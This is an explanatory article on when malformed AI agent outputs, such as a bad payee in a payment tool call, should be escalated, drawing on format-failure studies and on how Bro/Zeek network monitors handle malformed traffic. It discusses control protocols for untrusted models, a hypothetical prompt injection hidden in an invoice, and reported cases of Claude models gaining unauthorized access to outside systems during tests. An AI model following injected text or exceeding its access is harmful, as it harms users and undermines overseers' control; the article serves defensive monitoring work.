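# When a malformed AI output should be escalated rather than resampled

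## What happens when a model's output fails its format check

Many programs now act on the output of an AI language model. Engineers call the model an agent when it can take actions through the program, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and they call each request it writes for an action a tool call. The program reads tool calls mechanically, so each one has to satisfy a schema, which specifies its fields, types and limits. An output is malformed if it fails an automatic check of its form, for example because the JSON (the bracketed text format that most such systems use) is invalid, a field is missing, or a value is too long. Most programs then ask the model again, which usually works. Occasionally, though, a malformed output is a sign of something that a person or a stronger model should look at, so the program needs a rule for deciding when to escalate.

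Suppose an agent pays a property company's bills using a tool, `transfer_funds`, whose schema requires an amount, a currency, a short memo and a payee identifier. The identifier must be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits or underscores. The agent reads an invoice from the managers of an office building and writes a call with a plausible amount and memo and the payee `888_7th_avenue`. Because the payee starts with a digit, the program cannot accept the transfer request as written.

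The agent is invented, but its tool name and the identifier come from real sources. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, uses a banking tool of the same name in a worked example. The identifier comes from an experiment in Verma's *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), where one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models returned exactly this string for an entity whose name was a street address. A valid identifier existed, `building_888_7th_avenue`, but the task included no instruction to choose that one over another.

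### From the model to the action

The model's text must pass through a parser and a schema check before any money moves. The model's reply contains the tool call in a separate block, which holds the call's identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes this layout for Claude models. The parser turns the text into data. It fails if a bracket is missing, if the reply was cut off, or if the model wrapped valid JSON in the three backticks that mark a code block.

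The schema check then compares the data with the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to tools, requires this step. Each tool has an input schema, and the server behind the tool must validate all inputs. According to Model Context Protocol documentation, the standard's Python toolkit rejects a bad argument before the tool's own code runs. Similarly, in the Agentic AI Foundation's example, the arguments must match the schema before the bank's ledger runs.

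Some rules cannot be expressed in a schema. A Model Context Protocol proposal gives the example of a flight-booking tool, where a departure date can be correctly formatted but in the past, so the programmer has to write a separate check.

Nearly all of this checking tests form. Had the agent written `building_777_7th_avenue`, a valid identifier for the wrong building, the transfer would have gone through. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested the effect of this sort of mistake by inserting a wrong argument that always passed the schema into an agent's first tool call. In the 376 runs where calls executed and none failed validation, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Those runs are a selected group, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents, but a call that passes its format check can clearly still do a lot of damage.

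Providers can also restrict the model to text that matches the schema as it writes, which OpenAI offers as Structured Outputs. This prevents many failures, but the output can still miss the schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit partway through. Verma adds that JSON Schema, the usual language for these specifications, can't express checks such as whether two fields agree, so the program still has to run them afterwards.

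### Repair, resample, defer or audit

The usual response to `888_7th_avenue` is to resample, which means setting the output aside and asking the same model again. Verma's program appended the validation error to the conversation and allowed up to three more attempts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude retries two or three times before apologising to the user. It matters whether the model receives the error message. The Model Context Protocol proposal describes a coding assistant, Cursor, that would send a date in 2024 and then repeat the same call three times because the program around the model never passed the error on. Given the error message, the payments model would probably write `building_888_7th_avenue` on the second attempt, and the payment would go out.

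To repair an output is to correct its form by program, without asking the model again. Stripping the backticks from good JSON is a repair, and a safe one, since the contents stay as they were. Adding `building_` to the front of the payee is a repair too, but there the program is guessing which account should receive the money. (Some engineers use the word more loosely. In *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026), "repair" includes having a model rewrite the rejected call.)

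When a model makes a tool call that doesn't match the schema, the system can execute the action the call evidently stood for, or reject the call and let the model retry. Which works better seems to depend on the model and the tools. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), executing the decoded call raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, by 69 percentage points under one arrangement of the tools. Under another arrangement, rejecting the call and retrying did better by 13 points for the older Qwen2.5-14B.

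A program that defers will hold the transfer and pass the decision to a more trusted model or a person. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter arrangement for the company's own tests. When a classifier flags an attempt to escape the testing environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

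An audit lets the work continue and leaves a record for review. The agent retries, the building's managers get their money, and a reviewer later compares the rejected call with the accepted one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a commercial service of this kind, which reviews a model's reasoning and actions while the agent works. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI treats a flag as a reason to review the case, not as proof that the agent did wrong. It also tells developers to keep the tool calls and request records, and not to retry a stopped workflow automatically.

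Escalation means sending the case to a stronger reviewer, whether by deferring or auditing. A program can both resample a failed output and audit it, but it can't defer a payment that has already gone out.

### Four sources of the same broken field

A control protocol is the fixed rule that decides what happens to each model output before or after it takes effect, and it has to work even if the model is not trusted. Its designer therefore cannot assume, as someone writing an ordinary retry loop can, that the model was trying to do its job and made a mistake. The rule must give a tolerable result whether the broken field came from ordinary error, a system fault, hostile text that the model has read, or a model pursuing something it should not.

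Ordinary errors are common enough to fill a review queue by themselves. The nine models Verma tested failed on between 3.5% and 66.1% of attempts at harmless question-answering tasks.

System faults lie in the software around the model. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 1,286 tool calls in a benchmark on Moonshot's own service without a single schema error. An engineer then ran the same benchmark on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and got 218 usable calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* attributes most of the loss to software that left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying to it. Moonshot later tested other companies' servers and found widespread differences from its official service, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Companies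 that serve their own models have faults too. InfoQ (2025) reported that a server misconfiguration at Anthropic corrupted the output of several Claude models for periods between August 25 and September 2, 2025. Resampling does little to help if the next attempt passes through the same broken software.

Anyone who can write a web page, email or invoice that an agent reads can put instructions to the model in it, an attack called prompt injection. If the building managers' invoice contained a hidden line naming another account, the odd payee might be a sign that the model partly followed it. The vLLM engineer found a related effect that involved no hostile text. Kimi K2 writes an identifier for each tool call in a set style, but when the conversation history contained an identifier in another system's style, the model sometimes imitated it, and the parser discarded an otherwise valid call.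 Text that a model reads can therefore change the format of its output, though the Kimi case doesn't show how often hostile text does so.

The model itself can also cause a failed check. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model pursuing its own motivation against the user's instructions. Recklessness is a more ordinary version. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company found that they were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task. A model behaving this way may attempt an action that its tools do not offer, and the call will then fail the check. But hallucination can cause the same failure. Kimi K2 on vLLM, for example, sometimes called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available for the current request. A program usually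 can't tell from one rejected call whether the model was misaligned or only hallucinating.

### Rates, and an example deployment

A program can compare how often harmful and harmless steps fail the format check. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all steps that are harmful, is 1%. If 5 of the 10 harmful payments were malformed, the detection rate, the share of harmful steps that fail the check, is 50%. If 99 of the 990 harmless payments were also malformed, the false alarm rate is 10%. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here it is 5, meaning that harmful payments are malformed five times as often as harmless ones. If the ratio were 1, a format failure would carry no information about harm.

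A format failure is a cheap anomaly signal, meaning a sign of something unusual that costs almost nothing to compute. Such signals can be weak and still be real. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. (Strictly, that figure is not a likelihood ratio, because it starts from the signal and counts the violations.)

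Base rates can be far below 1%. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more incidents like the four it already knew of. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and a second scan, in which Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Many of the transcripts came from evaluations and training, so the count can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use, but it suggests how rare such events may be.

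The calculations below use one example company, whose agents take a million checked steps a day. All of its figures are invented.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
| --- | --- |
| Checked steps | 1,000,000 a day |
| Malformed outputs | 20,000 a day (2% of steps) |
| Harmful steps | 1 a day (a base rate of one in a million) |
| Share of harmful steps that are malformed | 10% (the detection rate) |
| Human review of one case | 3 minutes, $2.50 |
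| Automated review of one case | $0.02 |

The 2% failure rate is somewhat lower than that of the most reliable model in Verma's study. Because almost every step is harmless, the false alarm rate is also very close to 2%, which makes the likelihood ratio about 5. The least certain figures are the one harmful step a day and the 10%, because a real operator would seldom know either.

If the company sent every malformed output to a person, 20,000 three-minute reviews would take 1,000 hours a day. That is full-time work for 125 people and would cost $50,000 a day. Over ten days they would read about 200,000 cases, of which one, on average, would be harmful. The person who reviewed that case would probably no longer be reading closely.

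Suppose instead that the company silently resamples all 20,000, so nobody has to read any of them. The later attempt usually passes, the program discards the earlier one, and the records show an ordinary payment. But if `888_7th_avenue` came from a hidden line in the invoice, the error message has only helped the model format a bad transfer correctly, and the company has deleted the only visible sign that something was wrong.

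## Finding out why outputs are malformed

The example company gets 20,000 malformed outputs a day. A payee that starts with a digit, a reply that stops halfway and a refusal all fail the same check, but they need to be handled differently, so the company has to sort its failures by cause before it can judge what any of them means.

### What nine models got wrong

In August 2026 Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step task: name the entities in a question, gather facts about them, and write an answer. The questions came from two public sets, HotpotQA (general knowledge) and FinanceBench (company finances). Verma included the schema in the prompt and told the model to return only JSON, without code-fence backticks. Verma then checked each reply against the schema with Pydantic, a Python data validation library.

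The models made 3,997 attempts, including retries, and 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, produced 878 of those failures. Without it, the failure rate is 9.3%. The table gives each model's results under the study's main schema.

| Model | Attempts | Failure rate | Most common failure (share of that model's failures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence (72.9%) |
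| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence (61.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Schema returned instead of data (72.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Text too long (64.3%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier breaks its pattern (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier breaks its pattern (85.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Text too long (76.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier breaks its pattern (72.7%) |
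| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier breaks its pattern (88.9%) |

The shares for the last four models are rough because each is based on 9 to 14 failures. Even so, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed at similar rates for three different reasons, so an engineer could not work out what to fix from the rates alone.

Of the 1,126 failures, 60.5% had a code fence, 23.4% had text over a length limit, and 11.2% had an identifier that broke its required pattern, such as `888_7th_avenue`. In another 3.4%, the model returned the schema itself instead of data matching it. The remaining 18 failures were nine replies with prose before the JSON, eight with a value outside an allowed list, and one empty reply.

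These shares undercount some problems, because Verma's classifier gave each failure a single label and checked for fences first. When Verma stripped the fences and revalidated the contents, only 48.0% of the 681 fenced outputs passed. Of the 354 that failed again, 327 had text that was too long, 26 had a bad identifier and one lacked a field. The fence was the only fault in 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs, but more than half of Haiku's had another.

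Some of the fault lay with the schema. One field for notes allowed 250 characters, and the eight notes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that broke the limit ran to between 251 and 315. Verma checked the same stored outputs against a schema with higher limits, and all 18 of the model's length failures passed. Its failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6% without a single new request. Had the original 18 gone to a human reviewer, that person would have been reading text that was slightly too long. (The limit may still matter, of course, if a database downstream can't hold more.)

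### What the retries repaired

Retrying fixed 679 of the 704 first attempts that failed. The other 25 still failed after all three retries. Of those, 24 came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and ended by hitting a length limit.

The order of the errors in those 24 cases explains part of the problem. A field was too long from the first attempt, but Haiku also put a fence around every first attempt, so the error message reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of the cases the second attempt had a fence too, and the model got the same message again. On the third attempt the fence was gone and the validator finally reported the over-long field, which left the model one chance to shorten it.

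In the 25th case, GPT-4o mini kept breaking an identifier rule that was not in the prompt, even though each error message included the required pattern.

Verma suggests validating the contents of the fence before writing the error message, so that the message can list every problem at once. Of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, 354 reported only a parse error when the contents already broke the schema. Nobody has yet tested whether fuller messages would have fixed the 24 cases. Every retry in the study included the error, so the results can't show how much the message helped beyond simply trying again. The answers to both questions would affect how many retries a program should allow.

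### Valid outputs with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the contents of outputs were correct, which Verma did not. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the replies with a known answer.

On 5,000 text records, 19 of the 21 models produced unparseable JSON less than 2% of the time, and six never did. The worst, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, produced it on 13.2% of records. The median model's output matched the schema on 97.5% of records. But between 17% and 31% of the values were wrong, depending on the model.

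That range includes some format failures for the weaker models, because the benchmark counts every value in a malformed reply as wrong. Format failures explain little of GPT-5.4's error rate, since it satisfied the schema on 99.97% of records and still got 17.5% of values wrong. The scoring is also strict, and a model gets no credit for writing "United States" where the answer is "American". But other errors are substantive. In one meeting transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned the valid but incorrect string "25 to 35".

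Accuracy dropped further with harder sources. The best model got 67.2% of values right on text extracted from document images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Most models still passed the format check on at least 80% of the transcripts.

A valid output can still be wrong or unsafe, as with the payment to the wrong building. At the example company, nine in ten harmful steps pass the check, so no rule about malformed outputs will catch them.

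### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding is the usual way to restrict a model to text that matches its schema. It forces each piece of the output to fit a grammar that software derives from the schema.

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. With constrained decoding, a parser tracks the text so far and determines which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. The program sets all other tokens' scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, software can work out the allowed tokens for each parser state in advance, once per schema, so the filter adds very little delay.

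If p(v) is the model's original probability for a token v, and M is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in M)

for tokens in M, and zero for the rest. Suppose the payments model is about to write the payee and gives `888` a probability of 70%, `building` 20% and `seventh` 10%. The payee must start with a lower-case letter, so the filter removes `888`. The probability of `building` rises to 67% and that of `seventh` to 33%. Either way the payee now starts correctly, but the filter has no information about which account should receive the money. It also leaves no rejected call in the log, so a reviewer has no way to see that the model had put most of its probability on something else.

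Constrained decoding makes outputs fit the schema, but their content can still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Four of them satisfied the schema on 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks without constraints, and all five reached 100% with them. The constraints also corrected some wrong answers by making two models write receipt prices as numbers instead of text. But when a task needed a web search and an email, the smallest model called only the search tool, with or without constraints, because a single call satisfied the schema. Another model made both calls but wrote an email whose whole body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

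Constraints can also make answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to schedule 200 meetings. Every output was valid whether the prompt only requested JSON or the same schema was enforced, but enforcement lowered the share of correct outputs from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, a user asked for 30 minutes with Leo and the model booked 180. Ray recommends letting small models work out the answer freely and applying the schema at the end.

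The problem may not be limited to small models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), the large model Hermes-4-405B got 92.5% of outputs right on the first try with plain JSON but only 35.0% under a strict grammar, although weaker models tended to improve. Singh and colleagues found smaller effects in a test on 115 meeting transcripts, where the provider enforced the schema. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate on the format check rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but GPT-5.4's fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The share of correct values changed by at most about three percentage points. It seems safest to test constraints on the actual task before relying on them.

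Providers do not enforce every rule, either. Anthropic's structured outputs do not support limits on text length or on the size of numbers. Most of the company's SDKs remove such limits from the schema, add them to the field's description, and, if they validate replies, check them afterwards. Structured outputs would therefore not have enforced the length limits behind Haiku's 24 persistent failures. The feature can also return a value from a fixed list with the wrong capitalisation and no error, so a program that requires an exact match will reject an otherwise good output.

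### Truncation, refusals and empty replies

Even when output is constrained to a schema, a reply can fail to match it if the model refuses or reaches the length limit. The provider usually reports these causes in a separate field, so the program can check that field instead of inferring the cause.

According to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a response that the token limit cuts off in the middle of a tool call has the stop reason `max_tokens`, and the remedy is to send the request again with a higher limit. Resampling with the same limit may cut the call off again. The limit can also leave a reply with no visible text. The one empty reply in Verma's data had used exactly 4,096 output tokens, the maximum Verma had set, which suggests that the model reached the limit before it began the answer.

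A refusal takes precedence over the schema. When Claude refuses a request on safety grounds, the API still returns status code 200, and the stop reason is `refusal`. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models can add a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". OpenAI puts refusals in their own field and separately marks replies that its content filter interrupted. A program that checks only the JSON would record all of these as parse errors and lose the reason for the failure.

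Asking again in the same conversation is a poor response to a refusal because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a program that doesn't reset the conversation will get more refusals. A schema field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning can also cause a refusal, so the developer should ask for a short explanation instead.

Claude sometimes returns an empty reply with the ordinary stop reason, `end_turn`, typically after a tool result. One common cause is a program that adds user text right after tool results. The model picks up this pattern and ends its turn where the user's text would come. Sending the empty reply back unchanged won't help. Anthropic advises removing the extra text and, if that fails, adding a new message that asks the model to continue.

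A schema can also push a model to answer when it should not. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even if the input is unrelated, and may invent values to fill it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a similar problem with tools. In one benchmark, users left out information that a tool required, and the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. If an invoice doesn't identify the payee, a model may supply one that passes every format check. OpenAI suggests telling the model what to return in such cases, for example an empty field.

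### Malformed tool calls in agents

Verma and Singh and colleagues studied answers to questions. Agents' tool calls fail in some of the same ways, but the model can also call a tool that doesn't exist, leave out a parameter, or write no call.

Missing parameters were common in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests agents on puzzles with unfamiliar tools. GPT-5 left out a required parameter an average of 8.7 times per puzzle at one difficulty level, and MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times at a harder level. GPT-5 was also the only model that often wrote calls in the wrong format. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, GPT-4o mini made at least one call that broke its schema in 79 of 175 runs, though the researchers were also tampering with the first tool call in those runs.

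Sometimes an output is malformed because the model uses a familiar name instead of a valid one. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* describes a setup that merged several tools into one. The program rejected 66% of the calls made by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, typically because the model had called one of the original tools by name. Renaming the tool or listing the valid names in the error message is a more sensible response than escalating to a reviewer.

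Most of these errors seem to be temporary. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) studied agents that act in a physical or simulated space. In all 1,351 runs where the small model Qwen3-VL-2B made format errors, it later produced a valid call. The valid call may still have been the wrong action.

These figures will soon be out of date. The newest models in Verma's study were the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newest in Singh and colleagues' study were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's documentation already lists Claude Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which neither study tested. Newer models don't always fail less, or in the same way. GPT-4o often returned the schema instead of data, which GPT-5.6 never did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no code fences in 502 attempts and its successor produced many. A company therefore has to measure its own failures,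 and measure them again when it changes models.

### Sorting failures in layers

An ordinary validator stops at the first fault, so its log may contain one parse error for an output with three faults. A layered classifier continues checking after it finds a fault. Suppose the payments agent's call arrives as JSON inside a code fence, with the payee `888_7th_avenue` and a memo of 163 characters where the schema allows 140. The classifier would work as follows.

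1. Save the raw text and the stop reason before changing anything.
2. Look for an empty reply, a refusal or truncation. Here the reply has text and ended normally.
3. Strip any wrapper and record it. Here that is a code fence.
4. Validate what remains and list every violation. The memo is 23 characters too long, and the payee starts with a digit.
5. Run the checks that compare one field with another, as far as the data allow.
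6. Record the model, the schema version, the task and the number of the attempt.

The order of the checks matters. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, also inspects the raw output first, checking for an empty reply, then a missing call, then a wrong name or parameter. Its parser accepts several formats, so a classifier given only the parsed result would miss some of what the model wrote.

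Step 4 works better if the schema states length limits separately from patterns. Verma's identifier pattern included a maximum of 31 characters, so the validator reported an over-long identifier as a pattern error. Allowing more kinds of character would not have solved the problem. Step 5 needs its own code, because Pydantic compares fields with each other only after each field has passed on its own. In Verma's data, 1,122 of the 1,126 failures never reached that comparison, so the absence of mismatches between fields is only weak evidence that they are rare.

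Step 6 matters because the mix of causes changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on about 21% of attempts on both question sets, but code fences accounted for 81.4% of its failures on HotpotQA and 25.0% on FinanceBench.

The full list of violations also helps distinguish a problem the prompt caused from one it exposed. Verma tried a prompt that showed Haiku examples of correct and incorrect formatting. Fences fell from 49.0% of attempts to 25.0%, while failures labelled as too long rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. When long text inside fences was also counted, the rate was 37.8% before and 36.9% after, so the new prompt had exposed an existing length problem rather than made the model wordier.

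A program should do this sorting because people are not good at it. In a blind test, Verma labelled 100 failures by hand and agreed with the classifier on 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma could not confirm by eye that a text was too long.

| Cause | Identifying sign | Usual remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code fence or other wrapper | The contents pass once the program strips it | Repair by program |
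| Wrapper that hides another fault | The contents fail again after stripping | Resample, naming the inner fault |
| Text too long | Character count above the limit | Resample, naming the limit; compare the limit with normal lengths |
| Identifier breaks its pattern | Wrong first character, forbidden character or excess length | Resample with the pattern; give the model a naming rule |
| Schema returned instead of data | Top-level keys such as `properties` and `required` | Resample with the error |
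| Truncation | Stop reason gives a token limit | Send again with a higher limit |
| Refusal | Refusal field or stop reason | Keep the category; don't continue unchanged |
| Empty reply | No text, ordinary stop reason | Remove text added after tool results; ask the model to continue |
| Missing tool call | Text but no call | Read the text for the reason |
| Unknown tool or parameter name | Name absent from the current list | Return the valid names; consider renaming the tool |
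| System fault | Sudden rise in failures across many tasks | Fix the software around the model |
| None of the above | No known sign fits | Keep the raw text and treat the cause as unknown |

Sorting failures saves more work with some models than with others. In Verma's data, 29% of all failures could be fixed just by removing a fence. If the example company's failures were similar, a program could repair about 5,800 of the 20,000 each day without calling a model again. But if its agents ran on GPT-5.6, which produced no fences in the study, that repair would save nothing, and most of the failures would probably be bad identifiers.

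The signs in the table identify what went wrong with the output's form, but not always the whole cause. For example, a payee planted by a hidden line in the invoice would get the same label as a street address entered by mistake.

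## How network monitors handle malformed traffic

Since the 1990s, network engineers have also had to deal with malformed messages that could be either mistakes or attacks. An intrusion detection system looks for break-ins by parsing each message on a network according to its protocol, the agreed format in which two computers communicate. Some messages break the protocol's rules, and the designers had to decide whether the system would, by default, ignore them, record them, or alert someone.

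### How often harmless traffic breaks the rules

Bro, an early network monitor, began watching the internet link of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California in April 1996. In *Bro*, Paxson (1999) called it "sobering" how often legitimate traffic on that link behaved abnormally. A software bug could make two computers exchange 10,000 connection-closing packets in a burst. On foggy days, a microwave link across San Francisco Bay cut in and out, and packets circled past the monitor tens or hundreds of times. Some packets were marked "don't fragment" even though they were fragments.

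The hardest anomaly to interpret was a computer resending data with different contents. TCP, the protocol that numbers data and resends whatever gets lost, requires both copies to match, so the network monitor Bro raised an alarm when they differed. The cause could be broken software, corruption that the error check had missed, or an attacker trying to make the monitor read one text and the receiving computer another. Paxson found the attack extremely difficult to distinguish from broken software, and concluded that even clearly broken behaviour is not definite evidence of an attack.

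*Statistical Analysis of Malformed Packets and their Origins in the Modern Internet* (Bykova, 2002) quantified the causes of malformed packets. Between November 2000 and June 2001, Bykova recorded traffic on Ohio University's main internet link, which served about 20,000 computers, and identified every packet whose header broke a standard or should not have appeared on a public network. Of 248 million packets, about 62,000 (0.025%) were abnormal.

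| Probable cause, main link | Share of abnormal packets |
| --- | --- |
| Corruption in transit | 75.8% |
| Misconfigured computers | 17.8% |
| Unknown | 5.0% |
| Legal but unusual | 0.7% |
| Poorly written software | 0.6% |
| Malicious user | 0.03% (18 packets) |

Three quarters of the abnormal packets therefore needed no investigation. A receiving computer discards a corrupted packet and TCP sends it again, which is the network's version of resampling. The 18 malicious packets were all probes from scans, in which someone tries many addresses or ports to see which respond. Some of the unknown packets may have been malicious too, so the share could have been as high as 5%. Bykova looked only at headers and didn't try to find every attack, so the counts leave out attacks that arrived in well-formed packets.

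In a second recording, from a student dormitory network, by contrast, over 91% of the abnormal packets came from a single denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm a target with traffic. When Bykova removed that attack, 21,784 abnormal packets remained, and none of them appeared to come from a malicious user. The malicious share was either above 91% or close to zero, depending on whether the recording included that one attack. The example company would likewise learn little about a bad day from an average over a quiet month. A burst of identical failures is worth investigating even if a single failure is not, although a burst need not be an attack, as the foggy-day storms at Berkeley showed.

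Bykova concluded that header checks were not an efficient way to detect intrusions by themselves, but could be useful alongside a better method.

### Cheap checks that later caught attacks

Paxson's paper also contains a strong argument for keeping checks that are easy to add. FTP, a protocol for transferring files, lets a client tell the server which address to send a file to. The Berkeley team made Bro flag any command that named a third computer instead of the client's own, mostly because the check was easy to add. Months later, it caught the first of several attacks in which someone used an FTP server to send data to another site or probe it.

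The team then added a similar check for the opposite case, where an unexpected computer connects to collect the file. Paxson admits it was hard to see why anyone would do this. Several months later, the check caught an attacker who was apparently using the method to disguise a trail. It also produced some false alarms, because a legitimate client can have more than one address. Paxson concluded from these two cases that a monitor should sanity-check traffic as much as possible.

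The FTP commands in both cases could be well formed, though. The checks succeeded because they compared where the data was going with where it should have gone. The nearest equivalent for the payments agent would be to check that the payee matches the company named on the invoice, which a program can also do with little computation. The FTP cases are good evidence for lightweight checks in general, but weaker evidence that a missing bracket or a bad first character signals danger.

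### What Zeek logs and what it reports

Bro could recognise more than 70 kinds of anomaly. A table set the response to each kind, such as ignoring it, writing it to a file, or notifying staff at once. On a typical day the laboratory made about 1.2 million connections, close to the example company's million steps. The anomaly file gained several thousand entries, while all of Bro's checks together produced around 40 immediate notifications. Most of those were harmless too, and the team would have suppressed them if it had not also been developing the system.

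Zeek, formerly called Bro, keeps two logs. As Zeek's *weird.log and notice.log* explains, `weird.log` holds cases where the software had trouble parsing traffic under the rules of its protocol. Users can often ignore this log because of its volume. `notice.log`, the closest thing Zeek has to a list of alerts, holds situations that a script has explicitly identified as worth inspecting, such as a website certificate that fails validation.

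A notice is still far from proof of an attack. In one day on a home network, Zeek recorded 875 anomalies and 715 notices, and every notice was for a certificate that failed validation. One connection, apparently from a smart-home device, appeared in both logs, with a malformed web request followed about a second and a half later by a certificate failure. Zeek can match such entries because each one includes the connection's identifier. An AI company could match its own log entries by giving the rejected call, the retry and the payment the same identifier.

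The current default table has 169 named anomalies.

| Default action | Number of anomalies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log every time | 130 | A DNS record of unknown type |
| Log once per source | 22 | A failed checksum |
| Log once per connection | 10 | An over-long FTP password |
| Ignore | 4 | A closing packet with no known connection |
| Raise a notice once per source | 3 | A successful reply to an invalid request |

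Zeek logs 162 of the 169 anomalies in its table, as well as any anomaly missing from the table. Zeek describes the table as a starting point, since it is hard to judge whether a kind of anomaly is interesting without context. Even two fragments that contain conflicting data for the same stretch, which can be a sign of an attack, are only logged. The limits on repeated entries keep one faulty computer from filling the log.

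One of the three notices flags a flood of connection-closing packets, which Paxson had traced to a software bug at Berkeley. Another flags a request to open a connection that Zeek had already detected in progress. The third, `successful_RPC_reply_to_invalid_request`, has the clearest lesson for AI agents. A remote procedure call (RPC) is a request from one computer for another to run a function, much like a tool call.

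Zeek logs most malformed RPC messages without raising a notice. Similarly, a rule in Juniper Networks' *RPC* (2003) gives a request for an invalid procedure the severity "Warning" and recommends no action, because the sender may be an attacker or just a non-standard program. Zeek does raise a notice, however, if the server replies that an invalid request succeeded. Zeek's documentation gives no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that the malformed message has had an effect. Either the server accepted something it should have rejected, or the monitor and the server interpret the protocol differently.

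At the example company, a rejected call with the payee `888_7th_avenue` would go to the log. If the bank's ledger then showed a completed transfer to that payee, someone should look at it the same day. The cause might be harmless, such as a bank server using an older version of the schema, but the check meant to stop the payment has failed. Applying this rule doesn't require judging what the model was trying to do, and it should produce very few alerts if the check works.

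### When the monitor is at fault

Some anomalies come from the monitoring software's own limits. *What is 'Weird' in Zeek?* (Bannat Wala, 2019) lists the most common anomalies at a university over 24 hours. The largest group, 2.6 million entries, involved types of DNS record (DNS translates website names into numerical addresses) that Zeek could not yet parse. Another 2.2 million came from connections where Zeek received only one direction of the traffic, which can happen when replies take another route or the monitoring system sends them to a different sensor. Fragments marked "don't fragment", which Paxson had seen in clearly innocuous traffic two decades earlier, accounted for 750,000.

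Bannat Wala's example of a more suspicious kind, a failed checksum in ICMP, was much rarer, with 18,343 entries. Computers use ICMP for error reports and tests such as ping. Scanners often cause these checksum failures, but so do engineers troubleshooting a network. Bannat Wala therefore advises setting a threshold per computer before blocking anyone.

In April 2026 a single fix removed most of the anomalies logged at ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network. ESnet's engineers describe the case in an article published by Zeek. Their monitors were logging about 4.2 million anomalies a day. When they sorted the log by name, they found that just over 3 million were DNS messages with an unknown operation code, and nearly all of those had code 4. That is the code for NOTIFY, a routine message that a main DNS server sends to its backups when records change. Zeek's parser didn't recognise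 it. The monitors logged so many because they watched traffic inside the data centre, where the servers send these messages to one another.

The engineers changed Zeek to accept code 4, and the total fell to about 1.3 million a day. Two other groups of DNS anomalies barely changed. Messages with other unknown codes went from about 40,500 a day to 38,700, and messages too short to contain a full header went from 197,900 to 194,300. Two more kinds fell more sharply, one from 47,300 to 26,000 and the other from 24,200 to 4,300, which may be ordinary variation between days or a side effect of the fix. With three million false entries a day gone, the messages without a full header rose from 6% of the DNS anomalies to 66%, so an engineer opening the log would see them first.

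The company in the example could do the same with its 20,000 malformed outputs. If most of them come from one length limit that is slightly too low, raising the limit is better than ignoring length errors, because a memo of 5,000 characters would still fail. The engineers could then compare the error counts in the other categories before and after the change, and look into any that had also fallen sharply.

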